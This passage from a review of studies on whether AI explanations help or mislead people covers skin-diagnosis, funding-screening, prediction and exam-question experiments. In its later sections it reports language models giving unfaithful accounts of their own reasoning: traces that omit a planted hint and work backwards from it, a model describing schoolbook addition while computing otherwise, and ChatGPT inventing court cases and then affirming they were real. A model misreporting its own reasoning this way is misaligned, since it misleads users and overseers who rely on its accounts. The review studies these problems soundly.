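These figures allow a rough calculation of when the text would help more than confidence alone. If the AI is right in a proportion p of cases, the text gains 4.8 × p points and loses 6.5 × (1 − p) points. The two are equal when

p = 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 0.575.

People would score higher with the text than with only the confidence if the AI's accuracy were above about 57.5%, and lower if it were below that. The break-even point is above 50% because the text increased agreement with wrong diagnoses more than with right ones.

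The same arithmetic gives the expected change from working without the AI at all:

| AI accuracy | Confidence only | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +6.3 points | +10.0 points |
| 83.3% (as tested) | +4.7 points | +7.7 points |
| 70% | +1.6 points | +3.1 points |
| 60% | −0.7 points | −0.4 points |
| 50% | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |

When the AI is right 60% of the time, people do better with the text display than with the confidence score, but they would do better still without the AI. The AI has to be right about 61% of the time for the text display to help, and about 63% for the confidence display. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said a wrong diagnosis hurt people's performance more than a right one helped it, and that the average rose because the team had managed to train very good models.

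The break-even is only a rough estimate because it is based on two differences, each with a wide margin of error. The data are compatible with the text providing no extra gain when the AI is right, in which case the text would not be worth adding at any level of accuracy. The calculation also assumes that people would react to a weaker AI as they did to this one, although a weaker AI would make different mistakes and might show lower confidence. It also treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm about a mole, which few patients would accept.

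### Poor reasons that still persuaded

Three dermatologists rated every explanation from 1 to 5 on how accurately it described the photograph and how much it could support a diagnosis. The researchers classed an explanation as high quality if it averaged at least 3 on both scales, and as low quality otherwise.

When the AI was right and the explanations were good, text helped the public no more than heat maps or similar images did. Its advantage came from the poor explanations. Poor text raised accuracy by 11 or 12 points more than poor heat maps, and by about 9 points more than poor sets of similar images. People were apparently able to discount a bad heat map, much as the students in the cat-and-dog experiment marked down boxes around trees. A vague bullet point about an uneven border has no such visible fault. (The comparisons are numerous and the samples behind them small, so the exact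 sizes deserve little weight.)

When the AI was wrong, good text explanations left people about 12 points less accurate than good heat maps did. The difference between poor text and poor heat maps was not significant. A wrong diagnosis is harder to doubt when the reasons given for it are well observed rather than vague.

In one case, the AI called an abnormal but harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V explained that "the shape of one half does not match the other half." The mole was irregular, so a reader who checked the sentence against the picture would have found that it fitted. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented signs, unlike the system that cited a yellow cylinder in an earlier experiment. It more often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. Participants had also just learned the ABCDE rule, which the text applied, so it would have read like a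 good student's answer.

On photographs where the AI was wrong, participants' confidence also tracked their accuracy significantly less well with text than with the other displays. A general rise in confidence does not explain this difference, since average confidence rose by about 2 points with both the text and the confidence-only display.

### Doctors and the open question

Without the AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time. These scores are low, but the doctors had only a photograph and could not examine or question the patient, and the researchers had picked four conditions on which an earlier study found doctors' accuracy differed by skin tone. With the AI, accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points for the first diagnosis and by 43.5 points for the three diagnoses together.

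The plain display helped the doctors' first diagnosis most, and the text helped it least:

| Display | Gain in first diagnosis | Gain in any of three |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +25.8 points | +45.0 points |
| Heat map | +21.6 points | +48.8 points |
| Similar images | +21.0 points | +43.8 points |
| Text | +17.7 points | +36.9 points |

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same 25.8 and 17.7 for the published version and notes that the difference is not statistically significant. With so few doctors per group, the true effect of text could be anything from a large loss to a small gain. The ranking also depends on the measure, since heat maps came first when any of the three diagnoses counted. It is fair to conclude that no explanation showed a benefit over the plain display for the doctors' first diagnosis, but the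 claim that explanations harmed it is harder to justify.

When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy changed by about 2 points at most under any display. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but the doctors were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy couldn't fall far. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scored zero both times. So, unlike in the public's two-choice task, accuracy doesn't measure how often doctors adopted bad advice.

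The form also let doctors hedge by keeping their own diagnosis in first place and writing the AI's underneath, whereas members of the public had to give up their own answer to accept a different one from the AI. Many doctors seem to have hedged in roughly this way, because the AI's help added twice as much to the three-diagnosis score as to the first-diagnosis score.

The doctors often under-relied on the AI, failing to put its diagnosis first when it was right. On the four main conditions they scored 33%, but would have scored about 80% if they had always put the AI's diagnosis first. They therefore put the right diagnosis first for at most about 41% of the photographs that the AI got right. The experiment does not show how much of their apparent resistance to wrong advice came from recognising that it was wrong and how much from a general reluctance to take advice.

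With text explanations, the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Without the AI, the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08). With text, the correlation was 0.49, and text kept its advantage over the other displays when the AI was wrong. Text also raised the doctors' confidence by 3.5 points, although it improved their diagnoses the least. The stronger correlation is the study's most encouraging result for written explanations, but it comes from a small group of doctors and needs repeating.

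### Seeing the AI's advice first

Buçinca and colleagues had hoped that people who answer before seeing the AI's advice would follow bad advice less. Xu and colleagues could test this directly because they assigned the order at random. Members of the public who answered first ended up half a point more accurate than those who saw the AI first, and doctors who answered first were 2 points less accurate, but neither difference was close to significance.

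The case for answering first therefore rests on a different measure, the share of participants Xu and colleagues called "deferential" because they got photographs right only when the AI was right and never when it was wrong. Among the public, seeing the AI first raised this share by 8.4 percentage points on average. The share rose with all four displays, but none of the increases was significant after adjustment. Among doctors, the largest rise was 19 points, in the text groups, which is roughly four people in a group of about 19. After adjustment, that rise was 12 points and was not significant either (p = 0.15).

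*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes this as the weak point in doctors' resistance, and Xu and colleagues call it clear evidence that doctors should commit to a diagnosis first. The numbers are too small to be clear evidence. Answering first is still a sensible precaution, because it did not measurably reduce the public's accuracy and the faint signs of extra deference mostly pointed the same way. However, busy doctors may not put up with the extra step.

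The count of deferential people also wrongly includes anyone who ignores the AI completely but gets the two or three relevant photographs wrong on her own. A member of the public with average accuracy has about a 9% chance of missing two photographs, so the measure works tolerably well for the public. A doctor who is right 11.5% of the time has roughly a three-in-four chance of missing two or three, so among doctors the "deferential" label largely reflects an inability to diagnose these photographs.

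The same flaw weakens the finding that the most deferential people were the least skilled before they saw the AI. At that stage, deferential members of the public scored 65.8% and the others 72.5%. The gap is less than one photograph in 12, and the groups differ by definition in their final answers to two of those 12. People who know less may well defer more, but some of this gap would appear even if they did not.

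### Why expertise might protect

Xu and colleagues suggest that experts and novices use an explanation for different purposes. A doctor usually has a diagnosis in mind already and can test the AI's reasons against what she knows, while a member of the public has nothing to test them against and so treats them as part of the evidence. Text makes this easy because it states how the picture supports the conclusion, whereas people have to interpret a heat map or compare similar photographs themselves. For example, someone who reads that a border is irregular may start to see it that way even if the photograph is unclear.

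This account fits the public's results well. It is harder to confirm by comparing the public with the doctors, because the two groups did different tasks, and the doctors' task hid overreliance and let them hedge. To address this problem, Xu and colleagues gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students than among doctors, and 7.3 points higher among those who knew less about skin disease, both significant differences. But less skilled participants would misjudge more of the photographs even if they ignored the AI, so these comparisons do not separate deference from lack of skill.

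Protection did not grow steadily with years of practice, although Columbia DBMI reports that it rose directly with clinical experience. Participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years, but those with five to ten years, or with more than 20, did not differ significantly from the one-to-three-year group. Among the public, people with some experience of skin disease were more often deferential, but that difference shrank and lost significance when the researchers included people who had seen the AI first.

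If medical knowledge protects doctors from being misled by AI, they should lose that advantage where their knowledge doesn't apply. Khusainov's *Doctors Continued to Trust Mistaken AI Suggestions* (2026, in Russian) reports that Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested 223 doctors in such a situation. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug to which their medical training did not apply, and an AI sorted fictional patients into those more and less likely to respond. After each decision, the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered. They often kept following the AI's mistaken sorting even though the outcomes contradicted it, and in one experiment they failed to notice that the drug did not work at all.

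Explanations have also been tested on dermatologists, who know more about skin than primary care doctors do. Chanda and colleagues, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations modelled on those of dermatologists raised specialists' trust and confidence. In a later study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations also raised average accuracy, from 79.9% with AI that gave no explanations to 82.7%. Accuracy rose for 34 of the dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Even so, people who know enough to check an explanation may gain something from it that the public can't.

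People with less knowledge are not always wrong to defer to AI. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports a study in which an AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than expert dermatologists. A novice who follows such a model will usually do better, but she is also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

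### An old model with a narrow brief

Xu and colleagues ran both experiments in 2024, and their results for text depend on GPT-4V and the instructions they gave it. They concede that asking it to list only certain criteria may have made the text sound more confident. They also used GPT-4V's first output, without selecting or improving it. A current model might write better reasons for a wrong diagnosis and persuade more people, or it might say that the diagnosis looks doubtful if the instructions allowed it. The experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

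Newer models do not yet diagnose skin photographs reliably. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on photographs of 200 biopsied lesions. Each chose the correct diagnosis from six options for 42% of the lesions. An image classifier that Google first published in 2015, retrained for about twenty minutes on skin photographs, was correct for 62%. These figures can't be used in the break-even calculation, which assumes two possible answers, and lesions worrying enough to biopsy are harder to diagnose than most. But a person who photographs a mole and asks a chatbot about it gets the diagnosis and the reasons from the same model. In one of Lynch's cases, both language models misclassified a melanoma on an ear as a harmless growth and produced advice that the patient could go home.

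The photographs also came without the patient's age or history, and each participant judged only 12. Xu and colleagues want the work repeated in other branches of medicine. In radiology, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) have studied how explanations of AI diagnoses affect doctors.

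## Written rationales in screening and prediction tasks, 2025 and 2026

In the skin experiment, written reasons persuaded lay people more than any other display, but each diagnosis was either right or wrong. Much professional work has no correct answers to check against. For example, people who screen funding applications must decide whether an idea is good enough, and sensible people disagree about that. A language model can now recommend a decision on every application and write a fluent reason for it.

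### Screening health innovations for MIT Solve

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for ventures with a social purpose. The 228 screeners judged 48 real submissions to a 2024 challenge on health equity. At this first stage, they only had to decide whether each submission was good enough to advance. Their checklist included both objective and subjective criteria.

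Screeners made some decisions without AI. For others, they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the submission, either alone or with a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these three conditions. They regarded the rationales as plausible stories that fitted the recommendation, not as accounts of how GPT-4 had reached it.

The recommendation alone had a large effect. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the newest version of the study, reports that screeners shown GPT-4's recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, whether or not they also saw a rationale. Without AI, screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendations 54% of the time. On average, the recommendation raised agreement by about 21 points, and adding a rationale raised it little or no further.

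When GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on subjective grounds, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a written rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or a fail on objective grounds. This may be because screeners can check a factual claim against the submission, but nothing in the submission settles whether an idea is original enough, so they have little to weigh against a well-written opinion.

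The effects were similar for the 72 screeners whom the researchers classed as experts and the 156 others. The experts were employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve, who know the competition well but may know little about health care, so the result is a weak test of whether subject expertise protects screeners.

### Good ideas turned away

The researchers' conclusions about decision quality have changed between versions of the paper. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, screeners did better with AI than without it, but no better with rationales than with bare recommendations. The newest version, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found that bare recommendations improved decisions, "whereas narrative explanations do not, despite inducing higher compliance."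 The standard was the judgement of an independent panel, which Okoone says had four experts. An abstract for a November 2026 talk, posted by the seminar series TECHNIS, also reports the improvement from bare recommendations.

So the rationales either didn't help screeners or took away the benefit of the recommendation. Neither Wright nor Okoone gives the size of that benefit or a statistical test comparing rationales with bare recommendations, so the difference may be small, but no version reports that rationales improved decisions.

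The harm came from rejections. Even in the earlier analysis, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission with AI than without it. According to Okoone, rationales made screeners especially willing to follow a recommendation to reject. They then advanced fewer submissions that the panel would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that the panel would have advanced. Okoone says the researchers link this to a general tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Rejecting an idea also requires no further commitment, and screeners can use the rationale as an excuse.

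Whether this is a bad trade-off depends on which mistake does more harm. According to Okoone, the researchers' examples are Google Glass, which went ahead and failed, and Xerox's decision to end early work on Ethernet. First-round screeners have particular reason to avoid rejecting good ideas, because later judges will review the weak ideas that get through but not the good ones that were rejected.

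The 2025 version also warns that rationales may lead screeners to reject unconventional ideas with high potential. The tentative wording is appropriate, because screeners who reject more of the ideas that a panel liked are not necessarily rejecting more unusual ones.

### What the mouse clicks show

Lane and colleagues tracked screeners' mouse activity and treated more clicks on the AI's advice as a sign of deeper engagement. Screeners who engaged more with a recommendation to fail a submission on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when it came with a rationale.

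The link between clicking and disagreement may mean that reading closely helps people catch mistakes, but screeners chose for themselves how much to click. As the researchers note, someone who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked around to find support for her own view. Closer reading apparently helped people disagree where there was something to check, but the pattern reversed for subjective criteria. In the 2024 working paper, Lane and colleagues report that deeper engagement with recommendations on those criteria went with *more* agreement, especially when the recommendations came without a rationale.

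Because an override can also be a mistake, the newest version counts "productive overrides", in which a screener rejects a wrong recommendation. Wright reports that rationales suppressed these. That can be true even if the people who clicked most overrode the AI most.

### Making rationales more persuasive on purpose

In the 2025 version, screeners agreed more with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across criteria. This result is hard to interpret because a strong case for the verdict can itself make a rationale persuasive. To measure the effect of persuasiveness, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping the verdict the same.

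Laura Marusich and colleagues tested written rationales in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Their 320 participants made predictions about people from a short table of facts. Half predicted whether a person in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, with the amounts adjusted for inflation. The other half predicted whether a secondary-school student had passed a course, from facts such as the parents' education and weekly hours of study. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A quarter saw no rationale, and the rest saw one that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

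The researchers produced the three styles by changing only the last instruction in the prompt. They used only cases for which GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three instructions. The rationales were similar in length and readability, but the extreme ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, partly to make people read it. After six practice cases, each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

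Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive rationales would make people rely on GPT-4o more and judge less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = .44). Reliance did (p = .03), but it did not increase steadily with persuasiveness. Only the neutral rationale produced a clear difference in reliance from the prediction alone (p = .03). The difference was nearly significant for the somewhat persuasive rationale (p just under .09), and reliance fell again with the extreme one.

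Plain rationales made people follow the AI more, and exaggerated ones did not increase the effect. The researchers suggest that participants may not have found the extreme rationales convincing, perhaps because exaggeration is easy to notice. Removing exaggeration from a system's rationales would therefore not remove their effect on reliance.

When people saw only GPT-4o's prediction, they followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding a rationale increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some groups more. The researchers did not plan this comparison and report no significance test for it, so the finding is promising but not established.

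Accuracy did not change in the experiment, which rules out a large benefit but not a small benefit or a small loss. Chance alone moves a person's score on 20 questions by about 10 points, so with 80 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 4 or 5 points. GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time, so if people had accepted 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions, their accuracy would have risen by only 2 points.

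Persuasive rationales may have had other drawbacks. People took longest to decide after seeing the extremely persuasive ones, even though timing began only after the text had finished appearing. More people beat GPT-4o's accuracy with the prediction alone (30%) or a neutral rationale (31%) than with a somewhat persuasive (23%) or extremely persuasive one (24%), but these differences were not significant.

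### Good marks for the text, no better decisions

Researchers who build systems that write rationales usually grade the text. In a study by Lukassen and colleagues, rationales for an energy forecast scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. Their later paper, *Quality Without Usefulness*, used the same method to write new rationales and tested whether these helped with five tasks, including the comparison of right-week and wrong-week explanations described earlier.

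A statistical model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. A method called SHAP then calculated how much each input had raised or lowered each forecast. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the SHAP values into at most six bullet points. The same two models then acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgements about 60 test weeks and giving confidence ratings from 1 to 5.

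These are the results of the other four experiments, of which the last has two rows. In each, the readers had the SHAP values with or without the rationale:

| Task | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Predict how the forecast would change if its inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
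| Estimate the error after studying five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Recognise a sound forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Recognise a corrupted forecast as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

(In the third row, the rationales accompanied only the worked examples.)

None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant, and they are no larger than the expected noise. Without a rationale, the models scored 41.7% in the first task and 45.0% in the placebo experiment, even though they had the same information in both. The study found no benefit, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

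Lukassen and colleagues conclude that rationales inflate confidence, but their evidence is weak. The rationale raised confidence significantly only in the placebo experiment, by 0.14 points. Numbers can also make a reader feel well informed. In the first task, confidence rose far more, from 3.33 to 3.81, when the models received the SHAP values and the forecaster's error statistics without any prose.

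The last row is the strongest result, and it shows that an explanation can be faithful to a system and still make its failure harder to see. The researchers falsified the recent electricity readings so that winter weeks looked low and summer weeks high, then ran the forecaster again. The rationales faithfully described how the false readings had produced the forecast, but they didn't help the models notice that the readings made no sense for the season. Without a rationale, the models accepted 95% of the sound forecasts and 70% of the corrupted ones, a gap of 25 points. With one, they accepted 98% and 85%, a gap of about 13 points.

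It isn't clear how far this applies to people. Lukassen and colleagues think people may be even more easily swayed by fluent text. But a language model can read a table of SHAP values without help, so a prose version gives it little new information. Most people can't read such a table unaided, so they might gain more from the prose. The high marks for quality also came from a language model, so the study compares two kinds of machine judgement.

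### Thinking the AI competent, and following it into error

Buçinca and colleagues proposed that explanations make a system look competent and that people then follow its mistakes, but they never asked participants about competence. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues did ask, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). Their explanations were SHAP values for individual features rather than written rationales, but the study is directly relevant to how a rationale might work.

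Two hundred people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw an explanation. The AI was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its input data to make it wrong in half the cases. Participants got no feedback on their answers. On average, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so the advice slightly reduced their accuracy.

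Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "The AI is competent in providing car price estimations". Those who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and were more inclined to hold it responsible for the outcome. Both opinions were associated with more switches from right to wrong, and neither predicted switches from wrong to right. Among participants with the same views on the AI's competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer switches from right to wrong. Matschak and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects. Transparency helps people spot mistakes, but it also makes them trust the AI and leave the decision to it, and the second effect was larger.

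That is close to the mechanism that Buçinca and colleagues had in mind, but most of the causal chain rests on correlations between questionnaire answers. The researchers randomised only whether people saw an explanation. Explanations did make the AI seem more transparent, but their correlations with perceived competence (0.10) and harmful switches (0.11) were too weak to be statistically significant among 200 people. And because the questionnaire came last, someone who had just deferred to the AI several times had a motive to call it competent. The study supports a link between believing in an AI's competence and following its mistakes, but does not establish that explanations produce that belief.

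### Four standards for a right decision

Each of these studies defined a correct decision differently. For the MIT Solve screeners, a decision was correct if it agreed with a panel of four experts. Nobody knows which of the 48 ventures will improve anyone's health, and Lane and colleagues note that the quality of a creative idea can be hard to measure even after someone has carried it out. The study would have counted a screener who disagreed with both GPT-4 and the panel as wrong, even if her judgment was better than theirs.

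Marusich and colleagues used recorded outcomes, which were only partly predictable. A hard-working student with educated parents sometimes fails. If GPT-4o wrongly predicts that such a student will pass, the prediction is still sensible, and no rationale based on the same table could have warned the reader. This limits how much any explanation could have helped. But people who saw only the prediction followed it less often when it was wrong, so some of the mistakes were recognisable, and rationales seem to have made people less alert to them.

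The car prices came from a sales website, and most of the AI's mistakes about them were artificial. The energy study had the clearest standard of correctness, because the researchers could calculate each forecast's error from the meter readings and knew which ones they had falsified. Unfortunately, it had no human participants.

An unreliable standard also makes real differences look smaller. If a panel misjudges a proportion e of the submissions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the screeners' decisions, a true difference in accuracy of D points between two groups will appear as

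(1 − 2e) × D.

If an expert panel is wrong a fifth of the time, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 6, so a study that relies on expert judgement can miss a benefit or a harm that a better standard would reveal. Expert judgement can also exaggerate a difference. For example, if the experts and GPT-4 like the same sort of proposal, people who follow GPT-4 will appear to choose well whether or not those proposals are good.

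Screeners followed GPT-4's subjective rejections more often when it gave reasons, and this finding holds whether or not the panel judged the ventures correctly. The claim that screeners turned away good ideas does rely on the panel's judgments, and testing it properly would require following the rejected ventures for several years.

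## Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides for problems users cannot solve, 2026

Someone who asks a language model a hard physics question can hardly check the answer any better than a screener can check a funding application. A right answer exists, but she can't work it out, so she can judge only the text that comes with the model's answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of such text in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They concluded that reasoning traces and one-sided justifications persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their own figures partly contradict these conclusions.

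### What users see, and why it need not be faithful

Some developers, including DeepSeek, let users read a model's full reasoning trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what looks like a summary. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a cheaper, less capable model typically writes it.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argued that a justification written after an answer is generated like any other output. When a user asks for reasons, the model runs again without access to a record of the computation behind the answer, so the new text can't be a report on that computation. Asking for the answer and the reasons in one prompt may improve the answer, but in Sarkar's view the reasons are still just more output. He calls them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. His example is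 the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had checked the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and available in legal databases.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler demonstration. Researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. Alongside ordinary addition, the model used a kind of lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

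Sarkar's argument shows that a model's justification is not guaranteed to match its computation, but the two may still match. The same network produces both, and Hong and Roth found that self-explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. The argument also applies less well to reasoning traces. A model generates its answer from text that includes the trace, so the trace can be part of what causes the answer.

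To test how fully a trace reports what caused an answer, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, such as a note that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, a faithful trace should mention the note. In tests that Barez and colleagues review, traces did so about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Another team, using its own hints, measured 59% for DeepSeek-R1, so the rate depends heavily on the test. In one case, a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. The trace gave a derivation that arrived at 4, but the model had worked backwards from the hint.

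A trace can also continue after the model has in effect settled on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that this was common across nine models with publicly available weights. Many researchers rely on traces anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces, and estimate that 217 depend on traces accurately describing the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

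Hint tests may make traces look less faithful than they are on hard problems. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to reach its answer. A model doesn't need those steps to copy an answer planted in a hint. But a faithful trace can still record bad reasoning, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out, and then the user has to spot the mistake.

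### How well people read a trace

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influence later ones. The researchers deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick which of four earlier sentences had changed the later one when deleted. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

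In one trace, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, not on the earlier sentence that gave the distance. The model may not have needed that earlier sentence because the original question still contained the distance. This is a harsh test because it concerns what the model writes next rather than its final answer, so someone could fail it and still follow the mathematics.

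Readers are also poor at noticing what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI judgement about a moral situation, with step-by-step reasoning in which the researchers had sometimes planted an error. People reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contained a contradiction and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the explanations that had none. A confident tone made people report fewer errors but didn't change how much they trusted the system. An unmentioned hint is also a missing step, and probably harder to notice, since these participants could at least compare the reasoning with a picture and a description of the situation.

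Traces are more useful to people who can check the steps, as a radiologist can compare a rationale with a scan. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 adults recruited in university classes easier problems, such as school arithmetic, with the reasoning shown in six formats. With a plain step-by-step trace, participants located the planted error 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct traces. With the most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, they located the error only 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of correct traces.

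### The entrance-exam experiment

Palod and colleagues wanted problems that participants could not check, so they took mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited high school graduates, who would know the terms but would rarely be able to solve the problems. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. The researchers paid participants $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

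There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The fourth saw a justification by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth saw V3's arguments for and against the answer. Sarkar had suggested something similar in 2024, with a disclaimer that the arguments did not explain the model's behaviour.

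| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted (recall) | Accuracy of judgements | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53% | 47.3% |
| One-sided justification | 66.0% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52% | 43.6% |
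| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 47% | 40.9% |

The rates for wrong answers follow from the recall and accuracy columns. When the AI is right half the time, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so

wrong answers accepted = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy.

For the answer alone, this gives 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or about 53%. (The paper also reports these rates directly, and the two sets differ by about a point at most.)

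### Why "false trust" was highest without an explanation

Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided justifications "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone, but in their results false trust is highest for the answer alone. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge, but the result also depends on how they define false trust.

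False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people who see only the answers accept about 61 right ones and 53 wrong ones, so about 47% of the answers they accept are wrong. People who see a one-sided justification accept 75 right ones and 58 wrong ones, so about 44% are wrong. False trust falls even though they accept five more wrong answers, because they also accept 14 more right ones.

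The measure is useful to someone who has accepted an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. It is a poor measure of whether an explanation makes mistakes harder to catch, because it also improves when people accept more right answers. Overreliance, the rate at which people accept wrong answers, is a better measure of that. Overreliance was highest with the one-sided justification and lowest with the arguments on both sides.

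### Did the traces inform people?

An AI that is right half the time is a good test of whether explanations inform people or only persuade them, because persuasion alone can't raise accuracy in that case. Accuracy was higher with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone. With traces, people accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers but only about 2 points more of the wrong ones. By the rates the paper reports directly, they accepted no more of the wrong answers (54.0% against 54.2%). If these figures are accurate, traces informed people as much as arguments on both sides did.

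The figures are too uncertain to establish that either. Each group made about 200 judgements, so chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 10 points in accuracy between two groups. The largest difference from the group shown only the answer was 6.6 points. Differences in how often people accepted wrong answers are even less certain, since each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The clearest effect is that traces and one-sided justifications made people accept more right answers, but even that increase is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these results.

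Compared with seeing the answer alone, people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones when they saw arguments on both sides. The summary also improved both, by small margins, although the paper says only the two-sided arguments did. The two-sided group was distinctive because it accepted the same share of answers overall as the group without explanations, 57.3%, but slightly more of the answers it accepted were right. In earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, adaptive explanations that also showed both sides when the AI was unsure made people agree with the AI less but did not make them more accurate.

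People judged 60.4% of the AI's answers correctly with either reasoning traces or arguments on both sides. Those with traces accepted about 8 percentage points more of the right answers and about 8 points more of the wrong ones, and these effects cancelled out because the AI was right exactly half the time. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 73% of its answers correctly with traces and 66% with arguments on both sides. They would still accept fewer wrong answers with the two-sided arguments, which may matter more where mistakes are serious.

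In one printed example, R1 solved an integral correctly, and V3 argued that the answer might be wrong because someone could mishandle a substitution or get a sign wrong. V3 didn't identify any such error in the solution. An attentive reader might take that as a sign that the answer was right, but the study didn't test whether people distinguished hypothetical errors from actual ones.

### Helpful-looking traces and familiar problems

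Participants said that 83.0% of the one-sided justifications and 56.5% of the traces had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. If they were judging real insight into the process, the traces should have scored higher, because R1 generated them on the way to its answers, while V3 received only the question and R1's answer.

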